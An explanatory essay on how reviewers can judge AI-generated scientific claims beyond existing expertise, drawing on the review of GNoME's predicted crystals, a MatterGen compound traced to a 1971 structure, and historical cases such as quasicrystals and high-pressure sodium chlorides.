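# Machine scientific claims that no available expert can judge

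## What it means for a claim to lie outside every reviewer's knowledge

Scientists who use artificial intelligence (AI) have to decide which of its results to believe. AI systems now propose crystals, write mathematical proofs, design molecules and suggest explanations for experimental data. Usually somebody knows the field well enough to tell a sound result from a bad one, but sometimes nobody does. The proposed chemistry may resemble nothing on record, no scientist may have observed the effect, or the argument may span so many fields that no specialist can follow all of it. How people can still check such claims, and how well those checks work, concerns chemists and mathematicians as much as AI safety researchers.

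Some machine claims fall within what experts already know how to check. In November 2023 the AI company Google DeepMind announced GNoME, a family of neural networks that predict whether a crystal will be stable. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) reported 2.2 million new structures and listed about 381,000 as stable. *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning* (Merchant and Cubuk, 2023) explains that a stable material is one that does not decompose into similar compositions with lower energy. Many candidates began as known crystals in which the program had swapped some atoms for others, and about 232,000 of the 381,000 trace back to a partial swap. The claims were therefore fairly ordinary, despite their number. *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (Cheetham and Seshadri, 2024) points out that the predictions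 cover only crystalline inorganic compounds, and solid-state chemists already had a database of about 200,000 such entries to compare them with. Two experienced chemists could go through a sample and explain, entry by entry, what was doubtful or already familiar.

### Knowledge, oversight and tests

The two chemists brought *domain knowledge* to the job, meaning the facts, rules and known cases that a specialist uses to judge a claim in a field. Often the most useful part is a *known analogue*, an established compound, result or case similar enough to the new claim for comparison. For example, GNoME's list includes an arsenate of potassium and neodymium, which the chemists recognised as a near twin of a phosphate that other researchers had described in 1976.

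A *reviewer* is any person or group whose job is to judge whether a scientific claim is true, new or useful. Journal referees are reviewers, and so is an engineer deciding whether a predicted crystal is worth a month in the laboratory. *Oversight* means people checking what an AI system produces well enough to accept, reject or correct it. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) write mainly about high-risk uses such as medical diagnosis. They observe that an overseer needs both the understanding to see when action is necessary and the control to act. A reviewer faced with a claim outside their knowledge still has control, since they can refuse it, but they have no basis for refusing one such claim and accepting another.

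*Ground truth* is the correct answer, known independently of the system or person under test. An *independent test* is an experiment, simulation or formal check whose result does not depend on a reviewer's opinion of the claim. Some tests are more independent than others, as GNoME again illustrates. Merchant and colleagues computed the energy of their candidates with density functional theory, a standard approximation from quantum mechanics. They had also trained the networks on energies from the same method, so a systematic error in it would go unnoticed. They partly addressed this by recalculating with a more accurate variant, under which 84% of the two- and three-element crystals still came out as stable. Stronger evidence came from other laboratories, which had independently made crystals matching 736 of the predicted structures. But those matches cover only about one in 500 predictions,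 and chemists had chosen to make those crystals for their own reasons, so they are weak evidence about the entries that no chemist would have thought of trying.

### Whether a claim is true, new and important

Reviewers judge a claim on what Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era*, calls validity, novelty and significance, and they can be competent to judge one but not another. To judge validity, a reviewer has to follow the reasoning from evidence through methods and assumptions to the conclusion, which takes a working knowledge of how those methods go wrong. Novelty depends on what the field has already established, and significance on what people in the field care about; a reviewer often knows both before opening the paper. If the claim predicts a new crystal, for example, someone who understands bonding and temperature can say whether the atoms would settle into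 the predicted pattern. Finding out whether the compound is new mostly requires searching databases well, and a battery engineer may be the only person who can say whether it would be useful.

A result can fail on one criterion alone. The AI conference NeurIPS (2026) asks reviewers to assess quality, originality, significance and clarity separately. Its guidelines give the example of a proof that a linear classifier, which separates data with a straight boundary, cannot reproduce a curved one. The proof is rigorous and the result matters a great deal, but it is not original, because every reader already knows it.

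Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of mathematical problems, and a public website tracks which remain open. According to The Decoder, AI systems have several times "solved" one of them before somebody found the solution in an old publication. A mathematician who didn't know the older literature could have checked every line of such a proof without suspecting that the problem had already been solved. AI can also help find earlier work. Scientific American reports that two mathematicians used ChatGPT to find lost solutions to nine Erdős problems and partial solutions to eleven more. The significance of a result takes longest to judge. When an amateur obtained a new proof from ChatGPT in 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao called it a nice achievement and added, in Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI* (2026), that "the jury is still out on the long-term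 significance".

A *claim outside expertise* is one that no available reviewer has the domain knowledge to judge as a whole. The missing knowledge may concern any of the three questions, so asking whether anyone can judge the claim is too coarse. Truth is the usual worry, because a mistake about novelty wastes effort, while a mistake about truth can spread into any work that builds on the claim.

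### How a claim falls outside expertise

A claim can lie outside every reviewer's knowledge because it has no known analogue. One GNoME entry, TbSmF30, has thirty fluorine atoms for two metal atoms, and its predicted structure contains fluorine molecules that link the metal-centred units. Cheetham and Seshadri know of no fluoride with that feature. They still called the compound highly improbable at ordinary pressure, because it breaks the usual rules of valence, which govern how many bonds an atom forms. Without an analogue, a reviewer has to rely on general rules like these. The rules summarize many known cases, so breaking them is weaker evidence against a claim that is further from those cases.

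A claim can lie outside every reviewer's knowledge because the effect it describes is new. When Wilhelm Röntgen reported X-rays in 1895, no physicist was an expert on them, but any physicist with the right kind of vacuum tube could repeat the experiment, and within weeks many had. A machine's claim about a new phenomenon could be much harder to check if existing instruments do not register it. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) warn in *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey of AI systems that carry out research, that a laboratory can misidentify a new phase of a material (a distinct arrangement of its atoms) when none of its instruments measures the feature that distinguishes the phase.

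A claim can lie outside every reviewer's knowledge even when each part of it has an expert. Suppose an AI system claims that mineral dust changes rainfall in some region by carrying bacteria into the clouds. A mineralogist, a microbiologist and a cloud physicist could each vouch for one link, but none of them could judge whether the links work together, for instance whether the number of bacteria the microbiologist finds plausible is large enough to change the rainfall. Claims like this may become common, since *AI Finds A Way* (2026) suggests that AI can combine ideas from distant fields in ways that a single human expert would probably never come up with. Science has never depended on individuals who understand everything, and Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, accept that a group can understand what none of its members fully understands,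 provided that the members divide the understanding among themselves and the community as a whole can check and contest the result. Whether actual review panels meet these conditions is an empirical question.

### Lack of experts and lack of time

The 384,870 entries in GNoME's public database present a different difficulty, which is the time needed to check them. At ten minutes an entry, one chemist working 2,000 hours a year would need about 32 years to read them all. Cheetham and Seshadri had the knowledge to judge the entries, but they call a manual check impractical, and they looked at 250 entries from one list and ten, at random, from the full database.

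Checking is slow even when there are plenty of experts. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists rated 2,960 individual criticisms, taken from human and AI reviews of 82 papers, for correctness, significance and evidence. They spent 469 hours, nearly six hours a paper, just assessing the reviews. Ma argues that scientific publishing developed when producing a plausible paper took a great deal of skilled labour, which filtered out many bad papers. AI has removed most of the labour of producing papers but little of the labour of checking them.

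A claim can go unexamined because reviewers lack the time to judge it or because they lack the knowledge, and the remedies differ. If time is short, more chemists with the same training would get through GNoME's list sooner, and so would software. The method in *Geographic-style maps with a local novelty distance* took a few seconds to find close matches in the crystal database for 43 compounds from a robotic laboratory. Sampling also helps, because a chemist who can judge ten entries learns something about the other 384,860. None of this helps when the knowledge is missing, because more reviewers with the same gap couldn't judge the claims either, and a sample would be no easier to understand than the full set.

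Methods meant to let people supervise AI systems that know or can do more than they do are called *scalable oversight*, a term AI safety researchers have sometimes applied to both reviewers' lack of time and their lack of knowledge. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, cite a 2016 definition about making good use of limited human oversight and a 2022 definition about supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. They expect the volume of AI work to overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work beyond expert understanding. This forecast is plausible for the AI companies they have in mind, three of which report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. It is less obviously right for sciences in which a single strange result can matter more than many routine ones.

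### A matter of degree

Few claims are wholly opaque. The crystal-matching method just mentioned measures how unfamiliar a compound is by its geometric distance from its nearest relative on record. The distance is 0.022 for an oxide of zinc, chromium and iron whose nearest relative lacks only the iron, and 0.162 for one of zinc, nickel and antimony whose nearest relative has titanium and zirconium in place of nickel and antimony. This distance captures only the shape of a crystal. No comparable scale exists for phenomena or for arguments that cross fields, so reviewers have to describe in words how much they followed. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) does this with some care. It reports that human assessments covered every chapter and that no confirmed substantive error remained in a principal result, though several difficult steps were only partly reconstructed.

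A claim outside every reviewer's knowledge can also come within it as people learn. The amateur's proof from ChatGPT was hard to read, and an expert had to sift through it to work out the argument. Tao and a fellow mathematician, Jared Lichtman, then shortened it, drew out the central idea and began to see other uses for it. Within a short time the argument had moved from the edge of expertise to well inside it. Heidari and Mohseni base a rule on this possibility. They separate *verified* findings, whose correctness the community has checked by methods it accepts, from *understood* ones, which its members can also explain, defend and contest, and they want funders to pay for turning one into the other. Medicine, for example, has used general anaesthesia for more than a century without a complete account of how it works. Understanding can also be lost. If a field stops training people to do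 what its machines do, its members will no longer be able to judge claims they once could.

A claim nobody understands may still be easy to test. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) raises the prospect of proofs and technologies that people can check or use without the concepts needed to say why they work. How reassuring this is depends on the test available. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical paper on discovery with AI, describes three situations. A proof-checking program rules out false proofs of the statement it receives. A laboratory test or simulation can pass a bad molecule or fail a good one. Scientific hypotheses may be infeasible to test for years or may need instruments that do not exist, and *NOVA* treats guidance from human experts as indispensable in these cases. Nobody can give that guidance for a claim outside all expertise, so the worst position is to have neither a test nor a competent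 reviewer.

### The kinds of evidence

Ding and colleagues rank the checks available in different fields by how hard it is for a system to pass them without being right. Formal proof ranks first, then executable tests, then physical experiments and simulators. Expert judgment is sixth of eight, and the AI system's opinion of its own work is last. They add that one result usually contains several claims that should be ranked separately. For example, a chemical assay may establish that a reaction occurred without testing the AI's explanation of it.

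The same caution applies to research on how people cope with claims they cannot judge. Controlled experiments are particularly limited because researchers can score participants only on questions whose answers somebody already knows.

| Kind of evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Chemists' reviews of predicted crystals | How specialists find errors and old results by comparison with known analogues | How they would fare without analogues |
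| Historical cases | How scientists received claims that broke accepted rules, and what changed their minds | How often such claims turn out to be right, since failures leave fewer records |
| Theoretical arguments | Under what conditions a judge could, in principle, decide well without domain knowledge | Whether real judges and real AI systems meet those conditions |
| Peer-review records | How reviewers score work that is unusual or crosses fields | Whether the scores were correct, where no ground truth exists |
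| Controlled experiments | Whether a given kind of help improves the judgments of people outside their field | Whether the help still works on questions that no expert can answer |
| Systems that generate ideas | Whether AI proposes ideas that researchers are unlikely to have | Whether the ideas are true, unless someone tests them |
| Laboratory tests | Whether a design works, whatever reviewers thought of it | Why it works, or anything the instruments do not measure |
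| Computer-checked proofs | That a theorem follows, exactly as its formal statement reads | Whether that statement matches the claim in ordinary language, or whether the result matters |

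## How solid-state chemists judged the predicted crystals

The two chemists who reviewed GNoME's predictions, Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri of the University of California, Santa Barbara, had as much domain knowledge as anyone could ask of a reviewer. Cheetham had earlier held a chair at Cambridge and served as vice-president of the Royal Society. Seshadri is an executive editor of *Chemistry of Materials*, which published their review in April 2024, a little over four months after DeepMind's announcement.

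The chemists wanted a predicted compound to be credible (somebody could make it), novel (more than a trivial extension of a known compound) and of some demonstrated use. These criteria roughly match validity, novelty and significance.

The 250 entries that the chemists read in sequence were the first in GNoME Explorer, a list of 2,047 predictions with the position of every atom. They were looking for obvious signs that an entry was not new. Because this was a search for faults, they added the ten random entries from the full database. For comparison they used the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database, the standard record of crystals whose structure chemists have worked out. It had 299,045 entries that month, according to The Stack, a technology news site.

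Usefulness was the easiest criterion to judge. More than 41,000 of the full database's 384,870 entries, about one in nine, contain highly radioactive elements such as actinium, promethium or plutonium. A ton of uranium yields less than a milligram of the longest-lived form of actinium, so a new actinium compound is very unlikely to be used in industry. The few known actinium compounds have the same structures as their lanthanum counterparts, so the predicted ones are not very novel either.

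### Two compounds traced to known relatives

One of the first 250 entries had the formula Ac(ErB8)3, which suggests that each erbium atom (Er) is specially attached to eight boron atoms (B). The reviewers saw no such attachment in the structure. The formula contains one actinium atom (Ac), three erbium atoms and 24 boron atoms, so they regrouped it as AcEr3(B6)4, with one metal atom for every six borons. Any solid-state chemist would recognise that ratio as a hexaboride, a family that includes compounds of many different metals.

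The predicted dimensions fit this reading. In lanthanum hexaboride, a typical member of the family, the atomic pattern repeats in a cube about 4.1 ångströms wide (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). The GNoME compound repeats in a block 4.1 ångströms wide and 16.5 tall, the size of four such cubes stacked. The block is four cubes tall only because GNoME gave actinium and erbium fixed places in it. If the two metals were scattered at random over the same sites, every cube would be the same on average, and the compound would be an ordinary hexaboride containing two metals.

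Chemists call the first arrangement *ordered* and the second *disordered*, and most of the review concerns this difference. Heat favours disorder, because atoms can be mixed up in far more ways than they can be sorted, and chemists make most inorganic compounds at high temperature. GNoME's energy calculations leave this effect out because they apply to absolute zero and to small repeating blocks. How much it matters depends on the metals. The reviewers left open whether actinium and erbium might order. They thought disorder was virtually certain for terbium and samarium in another entry, TbSmSeO2, because the two atoms carry the same charge and have similar radii, 0.92 and 0.96 ångströms.

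The second example, Hf4Ir8N4NbZr11, came from the random ten. Hafnium (Hf) and zirconium (Zr) are two of the most similar elements in the periodic table, so Cheetham and Seshadri treated them as one. Niobium (Nb) would probably share the same sites in a compound made mostly of metal. Counting the four hafnium, eleven zirconium and one niobium atoms together gives sixteen, alongside eight iridium (Ir) and four nitrogen (N) atoms. (The review prints an intermediate formula that omits the four hafnium atoms, but the total is correct when they are included.) The ratio 16:8:4 reduces to 4:2:1, and a database search for zirconium, iridium and nitrogen found Zr4Ir2N, which other chemists had described in 1967.

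The one remaining mismatch was that Zr4Ir2N repeats in a cube, while GNoME's crystal repeats in a skewed box with angles of 59.7 degrees and a quarter of the cube's volume. But a cubic crystal whose pattern also repeats at the centre of each face can be described equally well by a skewed box of that volume with angles of 60 degrees. The predicted crystal was therefore the known one, distorted by a fraction of a degree, with three similar metals sorted into separate positions.

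Sorting the metals also changes a crystal's *space group*, the complete set of rotations, reflections and shifts that leave its pattern unchanged. Some movements that preserve the pattern in Zr4Ir2N would put a hafnium atom where a zirconium atom had been in the predicted crystal, so the predicted crystal has lower symmetry than its relative. A search by symmetry alone will miss the match. Only one of the ten random entries, an alloy of gallium, niobium and osmium, had the same space group as its known analogue. For the others, the reviewers had to know which elements can substitute for which. For example, they matched a sulphide of actinium, phosphorus and thallium to its analogue by treating actinium as lanthanum and thallium as rubidium.

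### What ten matches from two reviewers can show

The reviewers found a known structure for all ten random entries. They had yet to find a strikingly novel compound in either list, but they expected the full database to contain some. Ten entries were too few to settle the matter, because even if a tenth of the database, some 38,000 entries, had structures new to science, a random ten would include none of them about a third of the time. The reviewers also expected few new structure types because of Linus Pauling's rule of parsimony, the observation that crystals are made from a small number of repeating units.

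Two experts working together on a small sample can show that a method of judgment exists and lay out its steps for others to follow. Anyone with access to the database can check that Zr4Ir2N is there and that the sixteen atoms add up. But the review gives no error rate. Nobody had made the ten compounds, so the verdicts could not be checked against known results, and no second team judged the same entries independently. The review also lacked a control group, such as ten compounds that chemists had recently made and published as new. That comparison would have been informative because new structure types are rare in human work too, and many of those compounds would presumably also have had close relatives.

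### DeepMind's reply and the larger counts

Google DeepMind told 404 Media for *Is Google's AI Actually Discovering 'Millions of New Materials?'*, "We stand by all claims made in Google DeepMind's GNoME paper." It pointed to the crystals that other laboratories had independently made, and said that putting different elements into known structures, which the reviewers had criticised, was part of the design. In an October 2024 talk, Aykol (2024), a GNoME co-author, described another case, in which chemists had used GNoME's predicted stabilities in making new four-element chlorides.

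The review calls GNoME's overall compositions credible and the underlying approach sound, but the two sides disagreed about what counts as new. *New Crystal Structures Hide in Plain Sight* (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) defines a compound as compositionally new if nobody has reported its formula, and structurally new if its arrangement of atoms has no adequate precedent. Most of GNoME's entries have a good claim to be new in composition. Merchant and colleagues also claimed more than 45,500 new structural prototypes, against 8,000 in the Materials Project, an earlier database of computed crystals. The reviewers doubted that there would be many new prototypes. Part of this disagreement probably comes from ordering, since a program that gives hafnium and zirconium separate sites can count the result as a separate prototype.

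*Computed materials proposals depart from the structural memory of experimental discovery* (2026) compared 5,000 GNoME entries with 81,531 formulas that chemists had recorded since 1980, a larger comparison than any reader could manage. It found that 77% of the entries shared a pattern of proportions with a recorded compound, such as one atom each of three elements, but only 3.6% shared a combination of elements. The 5,000 entries came from a curated public release, so these figures may overstate how novel GNoME's output is in general. Still, they are consistent with the reviewers' view that the novelty lies mainly in which atoms fill a familiar pattern.

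A second comparison seems to contradict the reviewers. In *Probing the limits of materials design via a comprehensive crystal database*, Song, Pang and Cheng (2026) combined 55 databases into one of 14.6 million crystals and compared GNoME's entries with it under four criteria. The strictest required an exact structural match, and the loosest required only the same pattern of proportions and the same space group. Even under the loosest criterion, 45% of the GNoME entries had no match. If the chemists' method also failed to match 45% of entries, they would have matched ten random entries out of ten only about once in 400 tries.

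Luck is therefore a poor explanation, and it is more likely that the two methods match different things. Hf4Ir8N4NbZr11 has five elements and Zr4Ir2N has three, so their proportions differ, and their space groups differ too. They become the same compound only after a chemist merges the metals, a step that none of the four criteria includes. Song and colleagues caution that an unrecorded composition may not be new, because 87% of GNoME's entries contain four or five elements and the databases hold few such compounds. The chemists' step is hard to automate. A program could look for a prediction among all possible orderings of every known disordered compound, but *Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions* (2026) describes generating them all as computationally prohibitive.

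Whether the merging is justified depends on how the metals behave when heated. *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (2026) reports attempts to make 34 compounds predicted in three other large databases. Eight formed, three of which chemists had already reported. All eight were among the eleven that a separate model rated as unlikely to be disordered and that passed two stability checks. This fits the reviewers' suspicion of ordered predictions, but because the selection combined disorder with stability, the result cannot show how much of the failure was due to disorder alone.

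### MatterGen and a compound from 1971

A more recent case is MatterGen, a Microsoft program that generates crystal structures with properties the user asks for. Its developers compared its output with a reference set of known crystals to check that it was new. In January 2025 they announced that they had synthesised one prediction, the tantalum chromium oxide TaCr2O6. The two metals had mixed in the product, so the developers described it as a disordered version of the predicted compound.

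In *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, Juelsholt (2026) reanalyzed the published data and found that the product has the same structure as a compound with equal amounts of tantalum and chromium, which chemists first reported in 1971. The drawings of the two look different because they show the structures from different angles. After a 90-degree rotation, the oxygen atoms coincide within measurement error, and the repeating blocks differ in size by less than 1%. The older compound was in the reference set the developers used to check for novelty, and ordered versions of it were in MatterGen's training data.

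Juelsholt also refitted the X-ray measurements and found that tantalum made up about 43% of the metal atoms in the product, closer to the 50% in the old compound than to the 33% in the target. The journal's referees had not caught that the original fit assumed the atoms did not vibrate, which is physically impossible and skews the estimate of composition.

Juelsholt concludes that MatterGen cannot distinguish its predictions from its training data, so a person has to inspect every predicted compound before anyone calls it new. The first claim is broader than its evidence, which consists of one compound examined closely and some iron-based oxides that MatterGen's developers had already flagged as probable ordered versions of known disordered ones. Juelsholt could not identify any other published MatterGen prediction as a compound already on record. The exact proportions of TaCr2O6 had also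 not been reported before, and chemists disagree about whether a new point in a known series of mixtures counts as a new material. Juelsholt argues that it could if the new proportions were better for some purpose, but the 1971 compound resists compression more strongly, at 181 gigapascals against 169 for TaCr2O6.

The second half of the conclusion is better supported. *Atomistic Modeling of Chemical Disorder in Materials* (2026) points out that MatterGen's developers had tried to match ordered predictions against disordered known compounds, so this prediction got past a check meant to catch it. Other chemists had raised the same objection to the compounds reported by A-Lab, a robotic laboratory. For now, checking novelty takes a crystallographer who knows which differences between two structures are real, which limits how much a fast generator can speed up discovery.

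### A compound with no known analogue

TbSmF30, the fluoride for which the reviewers knew no analogue, was among the first 250 entries. Its terbium and samarium atoms each carry a charge of +3, so together they should combine with six fluorine atoms, not thirty. The reviewers found other entries with a large excess of such atoms, and suggested these entries may arise from a known difficulty in calculating the energy of a gas, in this case fluorine. They judged TbSmF30 highly improbable, with the qualification that this was "through a structural chemist's lens".

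That qualification is appropriate because the compound breaks a rule that has exceptions. Merchant and colleagues had loosened GNoME's valence requirements to avoid excluding compounds like Li15Si4, a real compound of lithium and silicon. The looser requirements let in both unusual real compounds and mistakes. Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, told 404 Media that most high school students could see something wrong with another prediction, H2O11.

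When the reviewers matched the predicted compound Hf4Ir8N4NbZr11 to the known compound Zr4Ir2N, the match made the prediction both more credible and less novel, because crystals with that kind of structure already exist. If a search finds no match, the compound may be a discovery or a mistake, and the failed search cannot show which. A compound that breaks general chemical rules becomes doubtful, but obeying them does not show that it exists, since many formulas obey the rules of valence and never form. These checks can therefore reject a compound without an analogue or leave it undecided, but they cannot confirm it.

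This also helps to explain why the reviewers found nothing strikingly novel but still expected such compounds to exist. Entries with close relatives were not striking, and the reviewers had no basis for trusting the rest. They expected some novel compounds to exist because the list was so long. Experiments have persuaded chemists to accept compounds and crystals that seemed to break the rules of the time, including unusual sodium chlorides and quasicrystals.

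Even without analogues for particular compounds, the reviewers could compare the symmetries in GNoME's whole database with those of known crystals. The two most common space groups in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database, Pnma and P21/c, together account for about 16% of its structures but just over 2% of GNoME's list. Both are centrosymmetric, meaning that the crystal looks the same when every atom is moved to the opposite side of a central point. GNoME's four most common space groups all lack this property and cover about a third of its entries. Only one of the 24 most common groups among known crystals lacks it, and that group accounts for about 1% of structures.

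A difference that large suggests a systematic cause, and the reviewers blamed the artificial ordering of similar metals. GNoME also searched a different part of chemistry from the one chemists have mostly worked in. *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025) found that 23% of the four-element compounds that chemists have made contain three or more metals, compared with 81% of the four-element GNoME entries that its model rated as possible to synthesise. This could explain some of the difference in symmetry, although compounds with several metals are also the ones in which similar metals are most likely to mix. The comparison can't show whether a single entry is right, because real crystals sometimes have rare space groups and wrong predictions can have common ones.

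A structure with no precedent can still be made of known parts. Zhang and colleagues made GdNiSn4, a compound of gadolinium, nickel and tin, and found no equivalent of its structure in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database or the Materials Project. MatterGen did not produce the structure in 10,000 attempts, even when given the formula. Yet the chemists could explain it as two familiar kinds of slab alternating, with each gadolinium slab shifted sideways from the last by a quarter of a repeat so that the atoms pack well.

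Their search also showed that other researchers had assigned the wrong structure to a related compound, LuNiSn4, in 2000. The Materials Project had carried the mistake over to several similar entries, which would have misled a reviewer who relied on them. Zhang and colleagues could correct it because they had grown crystals of both compounds and measured them with X-rays. They explained the new structure in terms of slabs afterwards, and nobody had to accept it on that explanation alone.

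## Past claims that broke the accepted rules of chemistry and physics

Cheetham and Seshadri's only grounds for doubting TbSmF30 were general rules of bonding, and such rules have a mixed record. Quasicrystals and the sodium chloride NaCl3 both exist, although they broke standard textbook rules. Claims that polywater was a new form of water and that LK-99 was a room-temperature superconductor persuaded some competent scientists, but impurities turned out to explain the results.

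### Quasicrystals

Until the 1980s crystallographers defined a crystal as a solid whose atoms form a regularly repeating pattern. Such a pattern can look the same after a half, a third, a quarter or a sixth of a turn, but never after a fifth. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Discovery of Quasicrystals* (2011) sketches a short proof. Suppose a flat repeating pattern has points around which a fifth of a turn leaves it unchanged, and let A and B be two of these points that are as close together as any. A fifth of a turn around A moves B to a new point of the same kind, and a fifth of a turn the opposite way around B moves A to another. The two new points are only 38% as far apart as A and B, which contradicts the assumption that no two such points are closer than A and B. With quarter turns the new points are exactly as far apart as A and B, so there is no contradiction.

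The proof is sound, but it covers only patterns that repeat. Crystallographers also believed, from experience alone, that every ordered solid repeats. Every crystal known in the nineteenth century fitted one of the 32 combinations of symmetries that repetition allows (Cahn, 2001, *Quasicrystals*). After 1912 crystallographers worked out structures from X-ray measurements using a method that assumed repetition, and the results usually agreed with the assumption.

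On 8 April 1982 Dan Shechtman, an Israeli materials scientist visiting the US National Bureau of Standards, passed a beam of electrons through an alloy with six aluminium atoms for every manganese atom, which he had cooled very quickly from its molten state. An ordered solid scatters such a beam into sharp spots, and the arrangement of the spots reveals the symmetry of the atoms. Shechtman counted ten spots in a ring, then counted them again in the other direction, according to Physics Today's *Nobel Prize in Chemistry honors the discovery of quasicrystals* (2011). A five-fold axis produces a ring of ten. From other angles the spots matched the symmetry of an icosahedron, a solid with twenty triangular faces, and icosahedra cannot fill space without gaps.

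Any crystallographer would have suspected *twinning*, in which several ordinary crystals grow together like slices of a pie and their combined diffraction spots imitate a forbidden symmetry. John Cahn, who had invited Shechtman to the Bureau, suspected it too. In many cubic crystals the angle of a slice is 70.5 degrees, so five slices nearly close the circle. But with five crystals, different spots would have come from different parts of the sample, and Shechtman traced every spot to a single grain. A beam only 20 nanometres wide, too narrow to cover several twins, still produced the whole pattern. Twins would also have produced rows of evenly spaced spots, and the pattern had none.

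The *Journal of Applied Physics* rejected a long manuscript on the alloys as unlikely to interest physicists. Shechtman and his colleague Ilan Blech then worked with Cahn and the French mathematician Denis Gratias to cut the work to three pages. The four published *Metallic Phase with Long-Range Orientational Order and No Translational Symmetry* in November 1984, more than two and a half years after the observation.

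The best-known opponent of quasicrystals was Linus Pauling, whose rule of parsimony Cheetham and Seshadri later applied to GNoME. "There is no such thing as quasicrystals," Pauling often said, "just quasiscientists." He proposed instead that the alloys were twins of a cubic crystal with a very large repeating block. In 1985 he gave the block 1,168 atoms and put the chance that it was wrong at 1 in 10,000. Cahn objects that this block fitted the powder measurements but not the published pattern from a single grain. Pauling proposed a different block in *So-called icosahedral and decagonal quasicrystals are twins of an 820-atom cubic crystal* (1987). By 1991, in *Analysis of pulsed-neutron powder diffraction patterns of the icosahedral quasicrystals*, he needed about 12,100 atoms for an alloy of palladium, silicon and uranium. Cahn knew of no one who had found either of the first two blocks.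 *The Equivalence Between Unit-Cell Twinning and Tiling in Icosahedral Quasicrystals* notes that no one ever detected the boundaries between the supposed twins.

Pauling had grounds for his objection. Alloys with large repeating blocks exist, often with nearly the same composition as a quasicrystal, and Pauling had often found correct structures by fitting atoms together. Shechtman's grains were also too small for X-ray diffraction, which is more precise than electron diffraction, and the rapid cooling had left defects that blurred the spots. But a large enough block can imitate almost any pattern, so Pauling could answer each new measurement by proposing a larger block. Cahn, who was a party to the dispute, says that American crystallographers largely avoided the subject because of Pauling's influence, though crystallographers elsewhere did take it up.

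In 1987, An-Pang Tsai and colleagues in Japan found an alloy of aluminium, copper and iron that stays icosahedral when it cools slowly. This let researchers grow large, nearly perfect grains and measure them with X-rays. The diffraction spots were so sharp that an ordinary crystal could have produced them only with hundreds of thousands of atoms in its repeating unit, which convinced most of the remaining sceptics.

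Researchers could use X-ray diffraction, an old technique, without knowing where the atoms were. According to the Academy, models of quasicrystals became as good as those of ordinary crystals only with work published in 2007. Researchers did need to know what an ordinary crystal would have to look like to be mistaken for a quasicrystal. It also helped that some mathematicians already knew a pattern could be orderly without ever repeating. Roger Penrose had designed tilings of this kind in the 1970s, and the physicists Dov Levine and Paul Steinhardt had calculated the diffraction spots that a three-dimensional version would produce. When Steinhardt saw Shechtman's picture, it matched their calculation almost perfectly. Shechtman and Blech had not known of this work.

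In 1992 the International Union of Crystallography (IUCr) published a new definition of a crystal as "any solid having an essentially discrete diffraction diagram" (IUCr, *Terms of Reference*), meaning a solid that scatters a beam into sharp spots. According to *Structures beyond superspace* (2015), some members of the responsible commission wanted a narrower definition based on the mathematics that explained the known cases, but the majority feared that it would also prove too narrow. In 2021 the Union broadened the wording again in its dictionary, and Brock (2021), in *Change to the definition of "crystal"*, calls that version interim.

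### Sodium chlorides

The textbook rule for table salt is that a sodium atom gives up one electron and a chlorine atom takes one, so the two combine one to one. NaCl3 would leave two chlorine atoms with no sodium electron to take. The reviewers raised much the same objection to the thirty fluorine atoms in TbSmF30. Researchers had squeezed salt at up to 304 gigapascals, about three million times atmospheric pressure, and seen only a rearrangement of the atoms. This seemed to confirm the rule, but they had compressed salt by itself, and no other compound could form without spare chlorine or sodium.

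*Unexpected stable stoichiometries of sodium chlorides* (Zhang, Oganov and colleagues, 2013) started with a computer search by USPEX, a program that imitates evolution. USPEX begins with random arrangements of sodium and chlorine atoms, in any ratio, with up to 16 atoms in the repeating block. Using density functional theory, it lets each arrangement settle and calculates its enthalpy, which is its energy plus the pressure times its volume. It then discards the worst fifth and makes a new generation from the rest. About 60% of the new structures combine pieces of earlier ones, 10% have some atoms changed from one element to the other, and 30% have a distorted repeating block. A typical run has 60 structures per generation and up to 50 generations.

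The researchers ran the search at six pressures, from one atmosphere to 250 gigapascals, and judged stability by roughly the same test as GNoME. NaCl3 became stable above 20 gigapascals. Na3Cl, Na2Cl, Na3Cl2 and NaCl7 followed at pressures between 77 and 142 gigapascals. At such pressures, the work needed to make room for the atoms can outweigh the energy of chemical bonds, so a tightly packed arrangement can be stable even if it breaks the usual one-to-one ratio of sodium to chlorine. The same calculations closely reproduced measurements of how ordinary salt shrinks under pressure, so chemists could judge the method on a known case.

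Ordinary salt was predicted to remain stable under pressure, so squeezing it alone would not produce the new compounds. The experimenters needed extra chlorine or sodium, and heat to start the reaction. They aimed for NaCl3 and Na3Cl, which required the lowest pressures. They put thin plates of salt in a cavity less than a tenth of a millimetre wide, between the tips of two diamonds, and filled the remaining space with chlorine or sodium. They raised the pressure to between 55 and 80 gigapascals and heated the sample with a laser. Near 2,000 kelvin the temperature suddenly jumped, a sign that a reaction had begun. They repeated the experiment several times from different starting pressures.

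X-rays then showed spots that neither salt nor the pure elements could explain. An earlier version of the paper (Zhang, Oganov and colleagues, 2012) gives the new cubic block a width of 4.611 ångströms at 60 gigapascals, against a predicted 4.602. That version leaves the composition open, because NaCl7 has a block of almost the same size. The 2013 version has stronger evidence. When the experimenters lowered the pressure below 54 gigapascals, the cubic NaCl3 gave way to a second structure that the search had also predicted, though the two coexisted over a wide range. By then they had also made Na3Cl, and in both compounds the frequencies at which the atoms vibrate mostly matched the calculations. A few extra vibrations, which the ideal structure forbids, may mean that sodium and chlorine atoms had partly mixed.

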